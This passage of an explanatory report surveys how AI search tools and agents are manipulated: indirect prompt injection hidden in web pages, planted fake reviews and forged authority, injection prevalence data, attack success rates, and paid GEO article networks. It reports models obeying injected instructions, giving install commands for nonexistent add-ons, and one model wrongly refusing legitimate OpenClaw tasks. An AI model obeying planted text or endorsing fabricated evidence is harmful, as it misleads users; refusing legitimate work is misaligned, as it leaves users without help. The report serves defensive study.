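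The products probably matter more than the language. When Luo and Chen repeated their test in English for smartphones, skincare and San Francisco restaurants, eight of the 12 models stayed within 10 percentage points of their rates in the Chinese test. How the pages were made also matters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted SearchGEO partly by detecting suspicious pages, but a real review with only one name changed has far fewer signs to detect. When Luo and Chen replaced whole pages with invented reviews, it was the only model that recommended fewer fake brands than before.

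HAE-GEO uses the newest models of the three tests, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6-sol and Kimi K3. These three models already have successors, so their percentages are more useful for understanding how these failures happen than for predicting what today's products would do.

### When every seller manipulates

In the tests above, only one side plants text, but in a real market rival sellers can all do it. Nestaas and colleagues studied this situation by putting pages for invented cameras and other products on their own website and asking Bing Copilot and Perplexity to compare the products. Most of the manipulated pages contained instructions to the model, such as to recommend only the product on that page.

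When a single seller manipulated its page, Bing Copilot's recommendation rate for that seller's invented camera rose from 34.0 to 59.4 percent, just above the 57.9 percent for real cameras from brands such as Nikon. When Copilot chose between two invented cameras, it recommended both every time if neither page was manipulated. If one page was manipulated, Copilot was 2.5 times as likely to recommend that camera as the other. Since its rate was already 100 percent without manipulation, the advantage came from Copilot recommending the other camera less often.

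The researchers then had four sellers compete. A seller could gain by manipulating the systems while the others stayed honest, but when all four did it, the systems recommended their products less often than if none had. Claude 3 Opus, which they tested through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything once several pages contained instructions. This is a form of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but all do worse when everyone acts selfishly than when everyone cooperates. Users also lose, because the answer no longer helps them choose a camera.

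These results are from 2024, and Microsoft added protections after the team reported the problem. The users' questions also told the search tools to look at the team's website, so the tests didn't require the page to rank in search results. But sellers can influence recommendations without planting instructions. *SafeGEO* (2026) found that rewriting pages they control could make AI agents significantly more likely to recommend flawed products. An honest seller whose rivals do this has to copy them or risk being left out of the answers.

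## Instructions hidden in web pages

Most of the manipulated product pages in the Bing Copilot tests relied on indirect prompt injection, meaning they contained instructions addressed to the model. Such instructions can also reach a model in an email or document. Unlike false evidence, which changes the information a model has about a product, an injected instruction is meant to change the model's task, so it can work without any evidence.

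*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". Earlier work had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing, but Greshake and colleagues showed that it could be someone who never touched the system. Bing Chat could read the page on screen from a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, and instructions on that page affected the chatbot even when the user couldn't see them. The researchers likened giving retrieved text to a model to running a stranger's program on a computer. The attack takes less skill than programming because the attacker writes in ordinary language and can leave the details to the model. They also found that a model might run further searches for evidence to support the injected text, or show the user only some of its sources.

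In December 2024 the Guardian tried this on ChatGPT's search feature, which was then open only to paying customers. According to heise's *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search*, the newspaper set up a page that looked like a camera review and hid a request for a favourable assessment in it. ChatGPT gave one, even though the ratings on the page were bad. The reporters asked about their own page, so they skipped the difficult step of getting it into search results. Jacob Larsen, a security researcher, told the Guardian that people might build websites just to manipulate chatbots, but he thought OpenAI could fix part of the problem. He seems to have been right about both, as researchers have since found thousands of pages with instructions for AI systems, and the newest models rarely follow them.

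### What people see and what the model receives

A web page is text mixed with code, and styling rules set the size, colour and position of each piece. Those rules can hide a sentence by making it the same colour as its background or putting it behind a picture. Other text, such as programmers' comments and descriptions written for search engines, never appears on screen. Most hidden text is harmless, like a menu that stays out of sight until someone clicks on it.

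AI search tools usually work from a page's extracted text, not from a picture of the page. If the extraction software discards the styling rules, hidden text looks the same as visible text. OtterlyAI, the brand-tracking company that ran the Reddit experiment, put white text on a white background on a test site and checked six AI search tools. Claude, Copilot and Gemini extracted the text and cited the page. An instruction hidden this way could therefore have reached those three tools, though they would not necessarily have followed it.

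Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, measured how much a page's format matters. They collected 100 different instructions from live web pages and had 13 models, 11 of them open, summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four formats.

| What the model received | Followed the instruction | Failed to give a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
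| An outline of the page as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The page's full code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| The server's complete response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Plain text was the riskiest format, probably because it leaves out the signs that a sentence was hidden. Khodayari and colleagues rightly warn that many of the failed runs came from pages too long for the models to process, and shouldn't count as resistance. But those runs explain little of the difference between formats, since leaving them out raises the rate for full code only to about 1.4 percent. The rate for plain text may even be too low, because converting a page to plain text normally removes comments and other undisplayed parts, along with any instructions in them.

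With plain text, small models followed the instruction in 8.0 percent of runs, compared with 2.4 to 3.4 percent for the other groups. In six runs across the whole experiment, a model pointed out the injected instruction but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German. An answer can therefore warn about an injected instruction and still be affected by it.

### How common the instructions are

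Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl's October 2025 data and confirmed instructions to AI systems on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. If each search returned ten random pages, about one search in 12,000 would include such a page. Real search results favour well-known sites, and the rate was lower among the 10,000 most popular sites. Most users will therefore seldom get such a page by accident, but an attacker who wants to change the answer to one question may need only one page.

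The true number is higher. The researchers looked for known kinds of wording, so they could have missed unusual phrasing, other languages and text inside images. A site can also show an instruction only to AI visitors and give Common Crawl a clean page. Social media is mostly missing from the data.

Two more sources of web data brought the collection to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages. The researchers sorted the instructions by apparent purpose, and some had more than one.

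| Purpose | Instructions | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it write nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Changing the task, with no clear aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Improving the reputation of a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing information | 13 | 10 |

Only about a tenth of the instructions were meant to improve someone's reputation, the purpose that matters most for AI search. Many of these had more than one aim. Among them, 1,040 promoted content or products, on just 35 sites, and 542 demanded citations, all on two sites. Another aim, found in just 48, was to promote job candidates, presumably to software that screens applicants.

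Much of the rest comes from a conflict between website owners and companies that collect data. Some owners forbid AI systems to reuse biographies on their pages, while others try to get form-filling bots to reveal themselves. Google found one site designed to lure AI visitors to a page that never finishes loading. About 78 percent of the instructions in Khodayari's collection were in the sites' own content, so owners probably wrote most of them, unlike the planted Reddit comments.

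About 70 percent of the instructions were in parts of a page that browsers never display. When the researchers checked the others in January 2026, 92 percent of those they could still find were hidden by size, colour, position or similar means. People often copied one another's instructions, and 54 templates accounted for 95 percent of the collection. The most common template appeared 3,504 times. A filter could catch most of today's instructions by recognising those templates, but an attacker could avoid it by writing a new instruction.

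Many of the instructions had been online for a long time. Of the pages with an Internet Archive copy from a year earlier, 66 percent already contained an instruction in that copy. This figure may overstate how long such instructions last, because it excludes any removed before October 2025. By January 2026, about a third of the instructions in ordinary page elements had disappeared, though some sites may have shown the checking software a different page.

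In April 2026, Google reported that its own search of Common Crawl had found a 32 percent rise in malicious instructions between November 2025 and February 2026. It counted attempts to steal data or destroy files as malicious. Khodayari and colleagues note that Google didn't estimate how common the instructions were, so the rise could be from a very small number. Most of what Google found looked like pranks or experiments by individual site owners. But one promotional instruction seemed to come from an automated search-marketing tool, which could put the same text on its customers' pages even if they didn't know how injection works.

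### Hidden commands and hidden evidence

Hidden text can try to influence an agent without giving it an instruction. In SearchGEO, Chen and colleagues hid two versions of a text in the same parts of the same harmless-looking pages. One was a command to the agent, while the other contained no command and presented apparent evidence for the invented product, written as if by a third party.

The hidden commands worked in 2 of 572 cases (0.3 percent), and the hidden evidence worked in 14 (2.4 percent). Eight of those 14 cases involved Gemini 3 Flash, which recommended the product in 8 of 44 cases with hidden evidence (18.2 percent) and 1 of 44 with hidden commands (2.3 percent). This was the largest gap among the 13 models, so its exact size is uncertain. Both versions failed every time on eight of the models.

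Chen and colleagues argue that safety training mostly teaches models to refuse explicit instructions and does little to protect them from false evidence. This makes sense because someone who asks about diabetes supplements has no use for a page containing instructions to the model, so a model can learn to treat such instructions as suspicious. But a report that a supplement lowered blood sugar in a trial is the kind of evidence the search is meant to find. A model that ignored all such claims would be useless for search. To reject only the false ones, it has to identify where a claim came from or find independent evidence. Even a system designed to keep instructions and data completely separate would have this problem, because false evidence is data.

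Training against commands is still worthwhile. In the 2024 camera tests, manipulated pages that mostly relied on instructions raised Bing Copilot's recommendation rate by 25 percentage points, far more than hidden commands did in SearchGEO. The tests differ too much to measure the improvement, but an attacker now has good reason to write a convincing review instead of a command.

There is also little sign that hiding evidence makes it more persuasive to a model. Visible pages with forged authority succeeded in 14 percent of SearchGEO cases, about six times the rate for hidden evidence. Hiding text mainly helps an attacker avoid detection by people, such as a user who follows the link or a customer visiting a company's website.

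### Agents that can act

If a tool only searches and writes, an injected instruction can distort the answer or add a harmful link, but the user can still read the answer and decide not to trust it. An agent that can also send email, fill in forms or run programs may carry out the instruction before the user sees anything. Greshake and colleagues described how an email assistant could become a worm, a program that spreads itself. The assistant reads a message containing an injected instruction, then sends the instruction on to other people.

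How well a model resists hidden instructions depends heavily on what it is doing. VentureBeat reports that when Anthropic tested an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 for its February 2026 system card, all 200 attempts failed when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6 percent. With the safeguards, that chance fell to 57.1 percent.

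These attempts were clearly not independent. If each had a separate 17.8 percent chance, the chance of at least one success in ten would be:

1 − (1 − 0.178)¹⁰ ≈ 0.86

That is already higher than the measured figure for 200 attempts, so some attacks must have been much less likely to succeed than others. Repeated attempts still matter, because many agents can visit the same page and its author can keep changing it. Anthropic tests its browser extension against an automated attacker that tries and combines many known techniques.

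Newer models resist these attacks much better. The Decoder reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios. On a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 percent, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that, in its agent safety tests, Opus 5 improved most in resisting injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model yet on an external injection benchmark.

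TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates when attackers typed instructions directly into the chat, but higher rates when the instructions arrived through tools and outside content. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Gavish (2026), of Google's security staff, similarly writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it isn't a problem you solve and move on from.

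An agent that resisted every injected command could still take a harmful action because of false evidence. Chen and colleagues planted three pages recommending a nonexistent add-on for OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant. The pages contained no commands to the model, but they made it look as if several sources agreed. GPT-5.4-mini recommended the add-on in all ten scenarios and gave the exact command for installing it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected it every time, but it also failed to give a useful answer in all ten scenarios when the search results were clean. If GPT-5.4-mini had been allowed to run commands, it could have run the installation command itself.

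## What more searches, agents and suppliers do to the risk

The simplest AI search feature runs one query and summarises the results. AI companies have added more searches per question, teams of agents, memory and connections to other companies' tools, and some assistants can now install software. These additions help a system find good evidence, but they also give outsiders more places to plant misleading content.

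### From one search to hundreds

Google's query fan-out can produce far more searches than the few in its lawn example. In AI Mode, a conversational version of Google Search, the Deep Search feature can run hundreds of searches for a single report, according to Google's *AI in Search*, from May 2025. PPC Land reports that Nick Fox, a senior vice president at Google, said one AI Mode request can involve tens, hundreds or even thousands of queries. By May 2026, AI Mode had more than a billion monthly users, according to Google's *A new era for AI Search*.

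ChatGPT's searches can build on one another. In OpenAI's example about cancer drugs, the follow-up search is for "CHS-114 conference 2025". The user never mentioned CHS-114, so the model presumably got the name from the first results, as a human researcher would. But if a planted page had supplied the name of an invented drug, the second search would have led into a data void, where whoever made up the drug could have written every page. The imaginary parent had to read a forum comment before looking up "Ulvexa", whereas the model picks up the name and searches for it without the user knowing.

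A deep-research agent can spend several minutes on these rounds of searching and reading, according to Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent*. Developers can also connect the agent to outside tools through MCP, a standard for linking models to other software and data. OpenAI tells developers that its deep-research models can combine hundreds of sources, including web pages, MCP connections and a company's own files. In the ChatGPT version, users can edit the research plan before the work starts, choose which websites to include and interrupt at any time, according to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*.

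Google's newest search agents, called "information agents", run in the background around the clock, monitoring blogs, news sites and social posts for changes that matter to the user. Google began rolling them out to AI Ultra subscribers in June, according to 9to5Google's *Google AI Mode starts rolling out Search agents* (2026). An agent that looks for changes probably focuses more on new pages, which people have had little time to correct.

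### The arithmetic of exposure

Suppose each search has a chance p of returning planted text, so its chance of missing is 1 − p. If the searches are independent, the chance that all n of them miss is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one exposure is therefore:

P(at least one exposure) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance per search | 1 search | 10 searches | 100 searches | 300 searches |
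|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 25.9% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 95.1% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

These values of p are only illustrations, because the real chance varies by question. The earlier rough estimate was that one search in 12,000 returns a web page containing instructions to AI systems. At that rate, a report based on 300 independent searches would have about a 2.5 percent chance of including such a page.

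The formula also applies to pages that refute the planted claim. If each search has a 30 percent chance of returning one, ten independent searches will find at least one 97 percent of the time. A data void has no such pages, so extra searches can only increase exposure to the planted claim. On a well-covered subject, the system will probably find pages on both sides, and the answer then depends on how the model weighs them.

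### Searches that return the same pages

Real searches on one subject aren't independent. Take ten searches with a 5 percent chance each. If they were independent, the chance of at least one exposure would be 40 percent, but if all ten returned identical results, it would stay at 5 percent. That looks like protection, but the average number of exposures is the same either way:

average exposures = n × p = 10 × 0.05 = 0.5

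When all ten searches return identical results, 95 questions out of 100 never retrieve the planted text. In the other five, every search returns it, and the nine extra searches add no new pages to check it against.

The 5 percent figure also depends on the attacker choosing a page without knowing which ones agents use. In the Reddit experiments by Zhang and colleagues, altering the most frequently retrieved page was enough to reach the agents in most runs. Overlap in the pages that agents retrieve therefore raises the risk from a well-placed page, even though it lowers the risk from one placed at random.

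Asking a second agent may not help much either. Of the 54 user-generated pages that came up repeatedly in Co-STORM's searches, 37 also did so in STORM's. For OmniThink, 23 of 40 did. The paper reports this overlap as Jaccard similarity (shared pages divided by all pages on either list), which is only 0.20 for Co-STORM and 0.13 for OmniThink, mainly because STORM's list is much longer. All three agents got their Google results through the same supplier, Serper, so agents that use different search engines might overlap less.

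In SearchGEO, the test by Chen and colleagues, a follow-up search got clean results from the live web only if it differed enough from the original question. The number of searches that did so gives some idea of whether extra searching brings in different evidence. DeepSeek V4 Flash made 1,107 searches over the whole test, and about 34 of them reached clean results. DeepSeek V4 Pro made 1,510, and about 483 did. The attack success rate was 20.1 percent for Flash and 9.1 percent for Pro.

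Across all 13 models, the average number of searches had almost no relation to the attack success rate (a correlation of about 0.15). Wider searching also does not seem to explain why Pro did better, because Gemini 3.5 Flash reached clean results in about 175 of 762 searches and still had an attack success rate of 25.8 percent.

### Three ways to build a research agent

STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink all used GPT-4o-mini and the same search supplier in the Reddit experiments, so differences between them come largely from their design. These are the results of altering one page per topic:

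| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it researches | Agents hold a conversation and build up shared notes | Three "perspectives" each ask three rounds of questions | It builds a tree of subtopics |
| What it passes on | Up to 1,000 words per turn, then whatever the agents cite | Up to 4,000 words of combined results | The three most relevant passages for each section |
| Planted share of the text received | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3.1% |
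| Cited the altered page, given exposure | 100% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Named the invented product, given exposure | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

A Co-STORM agent is supposed to cite a passage before it enters the shared notes, but every altered snippet that appeared in the search results got in. A passage needs only one citation in one turn to stay in the notes until another part of the system writes the report. The model writing the report works from those notes, not from fresh search results.

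OmniThink cuts retrieved text into pieces of about 1,000 characters, compares each piece with the section it is writing, and gives the model only the three closest matches. It named the invented product least often, even though planted text made up a much larger share of what it received. Zhang and colleagues credit the selection step. That is plausible, but the designs differ in several other ways, and the researchers didn't test OmniThink without that step.

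The step also measures relevance, which an attacker can imitate, as the kettle seller did by using the user's question as a title. When the researchers planted text in full Reddit threads, OmniThink cited an altered thread in 76 percent of the runs where one appeared in the search results.

STORM named the invented product more often than Co-STORM across all runs. It retrieved more than twice as many pages per question and came across the altered one more often, which outweighed its slightly better resistance. The researchers call Co-STORM the most susceptible of the three systems, which is true of one-page attacks when the planted text was retrieved. STORM's three perspectives use the same model and search supplier, so they are not equivalent to three independent researchers.

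### One search or several steps

Bi and colleagues tested whether searching once is safer than searching repeatedly, as it would be if more searching only added exposure. They used Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B, with the invented Chinese consumer brands from HAE-GEO. Both versions of the test used the same questions and collection of pages. In the one-shot version, the system searched once, received the full text of the top pages and had to answer. In the other, the agent had up to ten rounds in which to search again and choose pages to open.

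The multi-step agents recommended fake brands less often with both models, whether the prompt was ordinary or cautionary. The improvement was larger for Qwen3.8-27B. The agents also did better on questions where both versions had encountered the fake brand, so they weren't simply missing the planted pages.

That last comparison may make the multi-step agents look better than they are. They counted as exposed if a fake brand's name merely appeared in the title of a search result, whereas the one-shot system received whole pages praising the brand. Some of the agents' advantage could therefore come from reading less planted text, which would still be useful, rather than from judging it better. The agents were only modestly better at explaining why evidence was unreliable, often not by a clear margin. In most conditions, their answers were no more useful than the one-shot answers, or slightly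 less useful.

The extra steps also require more calls. Both models averaged between 10 and 11 per question, counting searches and page openings. Across all ten agents in HAE-GEO, those that made more calls tended to be fooled less (a correlation of about −0.6), but this may be because stronger models search more. The pattern also had clear exceptions, as Claude Opus 4.8 made six calls and was fooled in about 40 percent of exposed runs, while GLM-5.2 made ten and was fooled in about 55 percent.

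These results seem to contradict STORM's, where more searching coincided with more mentions of the invented product. One likely reason is that the extra steps serve different purposes. STORM gathers material for a long report and has no step for rejecting doubtful products. An agent in HAE-GEO can use its next search to check a brand it doesn't recognise and drop the brand if it finds nothing.

### The same software around different models

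A model in a real product runs inside other software, which supplies its instructions and tools and controls what it remembers. Chen and colleagues tested three models in a simple search loop and then inside OpenClaw, the personal assistant, with its default settings. These are the attack success rates:

| | All attacks, simple loop | All attacks, OpenClaw | Forged authority, simple loop | Forged authority, OpenClaw |
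|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 34.1% | 27.3% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 22.7% | 11.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 13.6% | 25.0% | 15.9% |

OpenClaw made two of the models safer. For Gemini 3 Flash, it made forged authority attacks succeed on 14 more of the 44 questions, an increase of 31.8 percentage points. Gemini's overall attack success rate hardly changed because other attacks became less effective. For example, the success rate of hidden evidence attacks fell from 18.2 to 2.3 percent. The researchers don't know which part of OpenClaw caused these changes.

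OpenClaw also needed three changes before the test would work. It normally keeps one continuous session, so earlier questions and answers would have influenced later ones. Its rules about when to stay quiet, meant for situations such as group chats, led DeepSeek V4 Flash to give no answer to 60 percent of research questions. Unless the user's message told the model to search, Gemini 3 Flash searched in only 29 percent of cases and MiniMax M2.7 in 0.3 percent.

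Without that last change, MiniMax would rarely have searched, so a user with the default settings would rarely have received a planted page. The attack would have looked less successful, but the user would also have gone without current information.

### When the recommendation is an installation command

In the same researchers' test of add-ons for OpenClaw, GPT-5.4-mini gave users a command to install software that didn't exist. The test also covered attacks other than three pages that agreed with each other. A single page with forged authority worked in all four scenarios tried, and so did text hidden in a page's code. Across all types of attack, GPT-5.4-mini recommended the fake add-on in each of the 26 cases, and the newer GPT-5.5 did so in 25.

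GPT-5.4-mini had endorsed an invented product in only 2 of 264 attacks in the main test, but its training probably covers diabetes supplements far better than add-ons for a new program. The problem extended beyond OpenClaw. In 18 cases split between it and two other add-on systems, Anthropic Skills and Hermes Agent, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 fakes, GPT-5.5 accepted 16 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none.

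Claude's record looks worse in tests where nobody had manipulated the search results. It wrongly rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons in eight of ten of these scenarios. When the researchers made four scenarios less risky, for instance by asking for a summary of flight prices instead of automatic booking, Claude stopped rejecting OpenClaw in all four but still failed to give a useful answer in three. It made no such rejections in small tests of Hermes Agent and of ordinary developer tools, so the problem seems to involve both the risk of the task and OpenClaw itself.

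Neither model would have helped a user tell real software from fake, because GPT-5.4-mini accepted both and Claude gave useful help with neither. Claude has a perfect score if only attack success is measured, but a user who can't get help with legitimate software may well switch to an assistant that recommends both real and fake software.

### Who can see, reproduce and repair an altered answer

The text behind an answer may pass through several companies. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT search in 2024, it said partners supplied some of the material directly. For business and university customers, OpenAI may also send requests to outside data providers for weather, sports and financial information. Research systems also have long supply chains, which are easier to examine because the researchers list the parts.

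| Part | Examples | Effect on an altered answer |
|---|---|---|
| Search interface | Bing; Serper and SerpApi, which supply Google results to other software | Determines which pages the model can receive |
| Crawler and index | Google's and OpenAI's own | A page has to be here before a search can find it |
| Cache or archive | OpenAI's stored pages; Arctic Shift, a Reddit archive | Can return text that its author has since removed |
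| Page extractor | Trafilatura, a program that pulls the main text out of web pages | Can lose honest text or pass on hidden text |
| Licensed feed | Publishers' articles; weather, sports and financial data | An outsider has to get text into the supplier's own material |
| Model reseller | OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models | A model's name or default route can change between tests |

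A licensed feed from a news agency is hard for an outsider to alter, but a licensed feed from Reddit is as easy to alter as Reddit itself, and the contract doesn't make the comments any more reliable.

Extraction can favour the wrong pages even when the software works correctly. In SearchGEO, about 30 percent of the honest results came with only a snippet, because paywalls or blocks on automated visitors kept the software from reading the page. Sellers want AI systems to read their pages, so a system may compare a two-line snippet from a careful publisher with a full page of advertising.

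No one outside the AI company can see the whole process. The user sees the answer and some links. Google shows website owners how often AI answers link to their site and for what groups of questions, so the kettle laboratory might notice its share falling, but it couldn't tell from this whether a false page had taken its place. Bing receives queries from ChatGPT's business customers without account or session identifiers, which protects users' privacy but makes it harder for Bing to tell which queries contributed to the same answer.

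Researchers have similar trouble. Zhang and colleagues could see only the commercial agents' citations. Bi and colleagues got no intermediate text from GPT-5.6-sol, so they couldn't tell whether it had accepted a fake brand and later rejected it. Google's choice of index is also in dispute. According to PPC Land, experiments by the agency DEJAN suggested that AI Mode uses a faster retrieval system with lower-quality results. Google hasn't confirmed this, and its guide says that its AI features rely on its core ranking systems.

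A bad answer is hard to reproduce because the searches and their results can change between attempts. ChatGPT's queries can depend on the user's saved memories and, according to OpenAI, on approximate location, so two people who type the same question can trigger different searches. The agent may also phrase its queries differently the next time, and the search engine may have updated its rankings. If a company tries a customer's question and gets a correct answer, that is only weak evidence that the customer got one too. To check, the company would need the original queries and the retrieved text, which only the operator is likely to have.

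Reddit can delete a comment, a search engine can drop a page and an AI company can block a site, but none of these steps automatically removes copies that may remain in a cache, an agent's notes or a downloaded report. DuckDuckGo could correct its answer repeating the false claim that Trump had died of rabies without getting the source article taken down, but other AI search tools could still find that article.

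### Whether complexity breeds failure

The best-known argument that complicated systems are bound to fail comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Perrow thought serious accidents were inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers don't foresee. In a tightly coupled system, each event leads to the next so quickly that people have little chance to step in. Perrow also argued that safety devices can cause accidents because they add complexity.

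OpenClaw fits the first part of his argument well. Its rules about staying quiet stopped a model from answering ordinary questions, and something in its default setup more than doubled Gemini 3 Flash's vulnerability to forged authority. Nobody designed these effects, and testing the model or the software alone wouldn't have revealed them.

The case for layered defence starts from the same kind of multiplication as the exposure formula. If three checks each miss 20 percent of planted claims, and they miss them independently, the chance that a claim gets past all three is:

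0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

If three checks each miss 20 percent of false claims, and their misses are independent, 0.8 percent of false claims get past all three. If all three miss the same claims, 20 percent get through. Two relevance filters in a row would probably be close to the second case, since a page written to match the question should pass both. A relevance filter followed by a search for independent evidence would be closer to the first.

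In the experiments, adding more parts to AI search did not always make it less safe. OmniThink, which has a selection step, resisted attacks better, multi-step agents did better than one-shot search, and OpenClaw reduced attack success for two of three models. STORM's extra searches did increase the risk, mainly because they brought in more pages with no way to reject bad ones.

Coupling, or how directly one step triggers the next, seems to affect the risk more than the number of parts does. Someone who receives a deep-research report can read it, follow the links and wait a day before buying anything. ChatGPT's restaurant booking also pauses for the user to review the details and complete the reservation. An agent that installs an add-on as soon as it finds a recommendation has no such pause, even if the rest of the system is simple.

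Perrow wrote mainly about accidents, in which unlikely combinations of faults happen by chance. An attacker planting text can look for those combinations on purpose, by trying hundreds of wordings and keeping the one that works. A weakness that ordinary users would encounter once in 10,000 questions can then turn up every time someone asks about the attacker's product.

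## Who changes AI answers, and how often it works

Governments and political groups try to change AI answers. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) describes one such attempt, a network of fake local news sites in 14 US states. But the best measurements come from commerce, where firms sell generative engine optimization (GEO) as a service.

### What GEO firms sell

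Some of this work is ordinary marketing, such as making accurate product information easier for AI search to find. Evan Bailyn, chief executive of First Page Sage, described a less open method to the Wall Street Journal, whose January investigation PPC Land (2026) summarises. To make a client's hot tub ChatGPT's first answer to "What's the best hot tub for sciatica?", his company puts what it calls a "brand authority statement" on at least ten websites, most of which belong to its other clients. Each statement might describe the hot tub as the highest-rated for sciatica. A model that retrieves several of these pages gets the same kind of false agreement between sources that Chen and colleagues created in SearchGEO, except that real companies own the sites.

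Many of Bailyn's clients are fairly obscure makers of specialised products, such as industrial fittings. He had less success with a client that wanted ChatGPT to stop saying it came from China, because major news outlets had already reported its origins.

Bailyn says that 44 percent of his clients' referrals come from AI platforms, but he sells the service, and his clients pay for this result. Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, found in 2025 that AI search accounted for 0.5 percent of website visits but 12.1 percent of sign-ups. If that holds more widely, a small company could have good reason to pay for even a little traffic from AI search.

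The research firm iiMedia valued China's GEO market at 34.9 billion yuan (about $5.1 billion) in 2025 and expected it to reach 94.2 billion in 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks*. iiMedia also said the industry has no common way to measure results, so buyers can't easily tell what they are getting. Part of the money goes to companies that publish articles in bulk for AI models to pick up, which City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* calls a crucial link in the trade.

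Dan Houy closed Lorelight, his tool for tracking brands in AI answers, in October 2025 after concluding that the successful brands had no special techniques, just good content, a strong reputation and coverage in respected publications. But he was looking at brands that were already doing well, so his conclusion doesn't show whether planted text can help an unknown one. The marketing agency Fractl tested that with a fictional company. In the best case, AI models recommended it in 100 percent of runs, according to ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026). About half of the suggested brands changed when Fractl asked the same question twice.

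Aleyda Solis, who runs a search-marketing agency, separates work for brands that deserve to appear in an answer from work for brands that don't, but any agency can say its client deserves to appear. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) uses truth as the test, separating a benign form of GEO from "poisoning", which floods the internet with false information to create an apparent consensus. Chinese advertising law adds a test of disclosure, since readers must be able to recognise an advertisement as one. Tang and colleagues point out that under this rule, an unlabelled paid article is covert advertising even if it is accurate. Bailyn's ten statements could pass Solis's test if the hot tub is good, but they would probably fail the disclosure test. Disclosure is the easiest of the three tests to apply because whether someone paid for an article is a matter of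 fact, though an outsider usually can't see the payment.

### A network of accounts with hardly any readers

To find out who publishes such articles, Tang and colleagues invented a company, bought two articles for it from a GEO vendor and noted which accounts published them. They then collected the brand names promoted in those accounts' other articles, searched for the names on three Chinese platforms and repeated the process with the accounts they found. They counted an account as part of the network if it had published since the start of 2025 and did at least one of three things: promoted several clients, shared titles with another account promoting the same client, or promoted a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

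By October 2026 the team had found 3,755 accounts. It analysed 1,985 of them and classified 466,357 of their articles as paid promotion. The team was certain of payment only for the two articles it had ordered itself. It labelled the rest based on client names, title wording and each account's history. A person who checked 153 articles agreed with the label 89 percent of the time.

The check on the accounts is less reassuring. In a sample of 72, a person judged that 65 belonged to the network and seven didn't. The team's rule accepted 60 of the 65, but also five of the seven. About 92 percent of the accounts it accepted belonged to the network, compared with 90 percent if it had accepted all 72. The count may therefore include a fair number of ordinary accounts. It also misses many accounts that do belong. The team estimates that it found only about two thirds of those its method could reach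 on Bilibili, a video site that also hosts articles.

Earlier studies of Chinese search spam mostly found gambling, pornography, counterfeit goods and the like, but this network promotes ordinary products and services. Consumer goods made up 36 percent of the promotions for its lesser-known clients, health products 17 percent, financial services 14 percent, and beauty and education 13 percent each. The network also advertises GEO firms.

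On Bilibili, the median account in the network had nine followers, compared with 913 for the real news outlets the team found. Accounts on Baijiahao, the search company Baidu's publishing platform, typically had thousands of followers. One Bilibili account with a news-style name had three followers and had published 915 articles for 44 clients. The AI search tool Metaso cited it in an answer about private hospitals. Three followers would not justify the expense of running such an account, so it presumably relies on search engines and AI systems to find its articles.

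The articles changed as Chinese AI assistants began searching the web. On the main group of Bilibili accounts, ranked or comparative lists grew from 16 percent of promotions in 2024 to 57 percent in 2025. Most of the increase came from new accounts. Among accounts active in both years, the median share rose only from 7 to 10 percent. The titles often repeat a buyer's question, such as which brand of liver-support tablets is best, as the kettle seller did. AI systems cited one page about pills for fatty liver that ended by advising patients to choose a brand such as the client's and keep taking it.

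Many of the articles come from shared templates. The accounts posted the most common title, a top-ten list for anti-wrinkle skincare, 751 times under 215 names. Of the Bilibili titles that reappeared on Baijiahao, 49 percent did so within an hour.

### How much of it reached AI answers

Tang and colleagues then asked nine AI systems nine questions, usually three times each, and traced the pages the systems cited. The questions came from the titles of the network's own articles, so the results show the network's presence in answers on topics it had targeted, not in AI answers generally.

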